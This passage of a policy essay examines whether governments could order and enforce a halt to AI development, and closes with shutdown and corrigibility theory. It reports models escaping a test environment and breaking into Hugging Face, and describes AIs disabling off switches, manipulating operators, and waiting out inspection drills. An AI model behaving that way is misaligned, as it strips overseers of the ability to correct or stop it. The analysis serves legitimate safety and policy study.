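Kokotajlo's main objection to shutting AI development down completely is that the halt probably wouldn't last, and progress would then resume at full speed. Governments abandon agreements, as the United States did when it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project also assumes a cheat could hide about 1.5 percent of a country's compute. It calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so a fifty-year halt would give it plenty of time.

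The history of nuclear testing supports both fears. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. The partial test ban treaty followed in 1963 and has no end date.

### Conditions for lifting it

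Some scientific pauses did end roughly as planned. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to match the level of containment to each experiment's risk, and most of the work resumed. The condition for ending the pause was clear and achievable. The biologists could also test their containment methods on harmless organisms first.

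Conditions for ending an AI halt could take several forms:

| Condition | How easily governments could tell that it had been met | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Very easily | The date arrives and AI is no safer |
| Working inspections and limits | Fairly easily | Inspectors are ready but nobody knows what is safe |
| A risk estimate below a set level | With difficulty | Companies put pressure on the assessors |
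| A solution to alignment | With great difficulty | Nobody can prove it, so the halt continues |
| Scientific and public support | By surveys and votes | Opinion changes for unrelated reasons |

In its proposals for domestic rules, the AI Futures Project treats a full pause as a stopgap until measures that would allow training to resume are in place. This is the second condition in the table, and the most practical for a first halt because officials can prepare for it and tell when they have finished. Meeting it would let development restart slowly, under supervision and with a further halt possible, but wouldn't establish that superintelligence would be safe. Plan A sets a much harder condition for its later pause, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and lets that pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

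A treaty also has to settle what happens if its members disagree about ending the halt. The vetoes in MIRI's draft suit people who fear superintelligence more than an indefinite halt. A government that shares Barnett's fear of an indefinite halt would want the halt to expire unless both China and the United States voted to renew it, and might sign only on those terms. The two sides could compromise by letting work resume automatically up to the capability level at which the halt began, and requiring both countries' consent to go beyond it.

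### Which mistakes allow a second chance

A government that halts training too early can allow it again, but it can't bring back the people who died waiting for a cure, and the public may be less willing to accept another halt when one is needed. If the government has let chips accumulate, restarting could also be more dangerous than never having stopped. It can reduce the last two problems, though not the deaths, by capping chip production and writing down the conditions for resuming in advance.

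Stopping too late is harder to remedy, because if a superintelligence with its own aims has already escaped, people may not get to make another decision. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that risks must be assessed in advance, since checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

This favours stopping early, provided the halt can end. Anyone who thinks the halt would probably become permanent has to compare two irreversible mistakes, so the size of the original risk matters again.

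Open releases involve much less guesswork. A company that holds back a model's weights for six months can still publish them afterwards, and outsiders go without that model in the meantime. But if it publishes them today and someone later finds a dangerous ability, copies will already be on other people's computers.

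## Whether anyone could still order and enforce a stop

Stopping early requires a government with legal authority over the companies that develop AI, and operators who can switch the system off. A company may refuse to switch off a system even though it easily could, or it may want to switch the system off but no longer be able to.

### What Washington can order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

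In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on export control law, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That law lets the department require a licence immediately by sending a company a letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for a model's weights, but ordinary customers use a model remotely and never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

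Anthropic obeyed quickly, but the order fell well short of a halt. It restricted the use of two finished models and left American staff free to train the next one. A company that keeps a new model to itself and lets only Americans work on it exports nothing.

The AI Futures Project claims that Washington could already make companies slow development itself, with "essentially no further preparation". It concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post replied that no existing law lets anyone do this, and considered two statutes that a president might try:

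- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president economic powers in an emergency that originates abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise tariffs. According to the reader, the Court counted it against the government that no earlier president had used the act that way, and no president has used it to slow a technology either.
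- The Defense Production Act, from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its purpose is to make factories produce more of something, so using it to make data centres do less would be another novelty.

Legal commentators mostly doubt that a president could impose such controls on AI companies without new legislation. Lawfare considered whether a president could force companies to submit models for vetting, and thought only the Defense Production Act worth a longer look. A separate Lawfare article says that the act's powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit AI awkwardly, and notes that Congress had extended the act only through September 2026. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without a statute authorising it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also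 concludes that Congress would have to act, because courts expect it to explicitly authorise policies of major economic or political importance.

In an emergency, a new law could produce an enforceable rule sooner than the four to six years the reader estimated, which included one or two years for an agency to write the rule. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it could write a simple ban into a statute without waiting for an agency. But such a law would probably follow a disaster, and by then the dangerous model would already exist. The AI Futures Project is right that the government could act fast if its leaders agreed, but a lasting limit on training probably needs a law that Congress has not passed.

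Courts would also uphold some parts of a halt more readily than others. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and academic research but not model weights. Licences for training and releasing models would therefore probably stand. A rule classifying AI research as secret would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to defend than its limits on training.

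### Pressure without a law

The government can also restrict a model's release by asking the developer. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

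A president could probably get a short pause from American companies this way, but a long one would be hard to sustain because a company could sue or wait for the next president. The public also can't check whether the government treats companies equally, because the White House refused to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System*). The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor he had invested in.

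In September six companies signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Companies would struggle to arrange a halt among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

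Several members of Congress want to supply the missing authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add language on containing AI systems to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when using it would be justified. Separate orders could turn off a company's public service, its internal models, and its training runs, but only an order covering both the internal models and the training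 runs would stop development.

The article also cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. But Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Beijing and Brussels

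China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. In 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and an industry worth tens of billions of dollars collapsed within months. They could stop a Chinese AI company just as abruptly. China's ordinary AI rules are narrower. The 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for public services that could influence opinion, but exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public.

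The European Union has the most explicit statute. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a risky model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. An American company could also comply by leaving Europe and continuing to train in the United States.

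| | Who could act now | What they could stop | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Commerce Department, by letter | Foreign access to a model, and in practice its release | Training and internal use by American staff |
| China | The Communist Party leadership | Any company's work, if officials know about it | Work that a company or military laboratory hides |
| European Union | The European Commission | Sale of a model in Europe | Development elsewhere, and most work before sale |

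No single government in the table could halt development worldwide, but the United States and China could together stop most of the leading companies. American officials would need a new law to do so reliably, while Chinese officials would mainly need to be willing.

### What outsiders would not see

A government with full legal authority to order a stop would still need to know when to use it. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could train a successor to its latest model before anyone outside had tested either one. If the successor is dangerous, stage 3 begins without any public event.

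*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "adaptation lag". At the time, the American and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before external release and could not track models that companies used internally. The paper came out of a workshop of 20 experts, and its contributors include researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories. It recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They should start before AI can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run.

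How much disclosure helps depends on how often it happens. California's law on frontier AI already requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the fast scenario, where r is 2 and the first doubling of software quality takes three months, reports after three, six and nine months would describe software 2, 6 and 68 times as good as at the start. The third report would arrive about five weeks before the series of doublings ended, and officials would still have to read it, believe it and act.

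Evaluators inside the company could notice a change within days. Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but lists no Chinese company among its partners.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then restrict the evaluators when they were about to recommend a halt. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, so a bank can't really refuse them. AI evaluators would need a similar right and a duty to alert an official who can act. Clymer and colleagues say governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

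Telling only the home government is also risky, because an official who learns that a domestic company is about to build superintelligence might use the lead against a rival country instead of ordering a halt. Telling both governments at once would reduce that temptation, but neither has agreed to it.

### Why a system might avoid being switched off

Suppose the official gives the order and the company wants to obey. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The op-ed treats this as science fiction, but the theoretical argument for expecting such behaviour is simple and doesn't assume that the AI fears death.

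An AI that plans its actions to complete a project might value success at 100 and failure at 0. If there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes, it expects a value of 90. If it disables the switch, and doing so uses up 1 point of value, it expects 99. Disabling the switch is the better plan for almost any project, because an AI that is off can't finish anything. The argument applies only to a system that pursues a goal consistently and understands what the switch does, which current models do unevenly.

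In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to design an AI that would accept correction. It would let its operators shut it down, would not deceive or manipulate them, would keep its safety measures working, and would build only systems that also accept shutdown.

An obvious way to keep an AI from resisting shutdown is to reward it for being switched off. Suppose it would get a reward of 100 for finishing its task. A shutdown reward below 100 still leaves it a reason to resist, while a reward of 150 gives it a reason to frighten people into pressing the switch. Setting the reward equal to whatever it would otherwise have expected makes it indifferent to shutdown, but then it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to put one in the helper programs it writes.

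The AI might also manipulate the switch to raise its score. Suppose the project is equally likely to score 100 or 0, so the AI's expected score is 50. The AI could arrange for people to press the switch whenever the project fails. People would then leave the switch alone only when the project succeeded and scored 100, and the compensation for pressing it would raise the score for failures to 100 as well. The AI's expected score would rise to 100, even though the project was no more likely to succeed. Soares and colleagues found ways around some of these faults, but no design with all the properties they wanted.

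A more recent approach is to train an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid and can press a button to delay their own shutdown. The training reward falls when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of run. The agents learned to collect coins well in both short and long runs while choosing between the two almost at random. An agent like this should not give up anything to postpone shutdown. The result is encouraging, but these agents are far simpler than a model that can run a research project.

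### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues get an AI to accept shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The AI's objective is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows which value is correct.

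Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the AI off when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The AI leaves the switch alone because the human's choice gives the AI information it lacks. This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 10p. At p = 1 both are worth 10, so the AI gains nothing by deferring.

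Human mistakes weaken the reason further. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

which falls below 0, the value of switching off, once e exceeds about 43 percent. A more confident AI tolerates far fewer mistakes before it prefers to act alone.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
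|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The AI will also act if it is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, and the human will then get −2 on average.

The game is a poor model of a government's halt order because the human in the game knows the value of the one action proposed, while an official who orders a halt doesn't know which of a system's actions are dangerous and stops the useful ones too. A system confident that its medical research saves lives might treat the order as a human error, which under the game's logic would give it a reason to carry on. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help defy the order if it obeys only its developer and the developer wants to defy the government.

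### What happened in 2026

In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released.

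The two incidents show that current systems sometimes exceed a task's limits to complete it, as one would expect from the argument about shutdown. They are weaker evidence that a system would resist being switched off, because getting around an obstacle is different from resisting an operator who tries to end the run. Amodei describes the agents in the July breach as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. If that is accurate, they put the task ahead of their own survival, and switching off one agent might do little to stop the others.

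Hugging Face contained the July intrusion. OpenAI had full control of its own computers at the time, but it didn't know its models were responsible, so it had no reason to stop them. A more capable system might hide its activity for longer or copy itself elsewhere, and recovering every copy might then be impossible. Success against the July models is therefore poor evidence that people could stop such a system. The breach doesn't prove that they couldn't, either, since a company that expected an escape could guard against it much better.

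The employees' concerns deserve weight because these employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, though outsiders can't check their judgement. If the employees are right, a ban on releasing these models would not be enough, because the models would keep running inside the companies, where they could contribute to research and few outsiders could watch them.

Governments could learn more from unannounced drills, in which an inspector orders a company to stop all its internal models and training runs, times how long it takes and looks for anything still running. A drill would reveal forgotten servers, missing passwords and staff who didn't know whom to obey. It would reveal less about a model capable enough to recognise the drill and wait for it to end.
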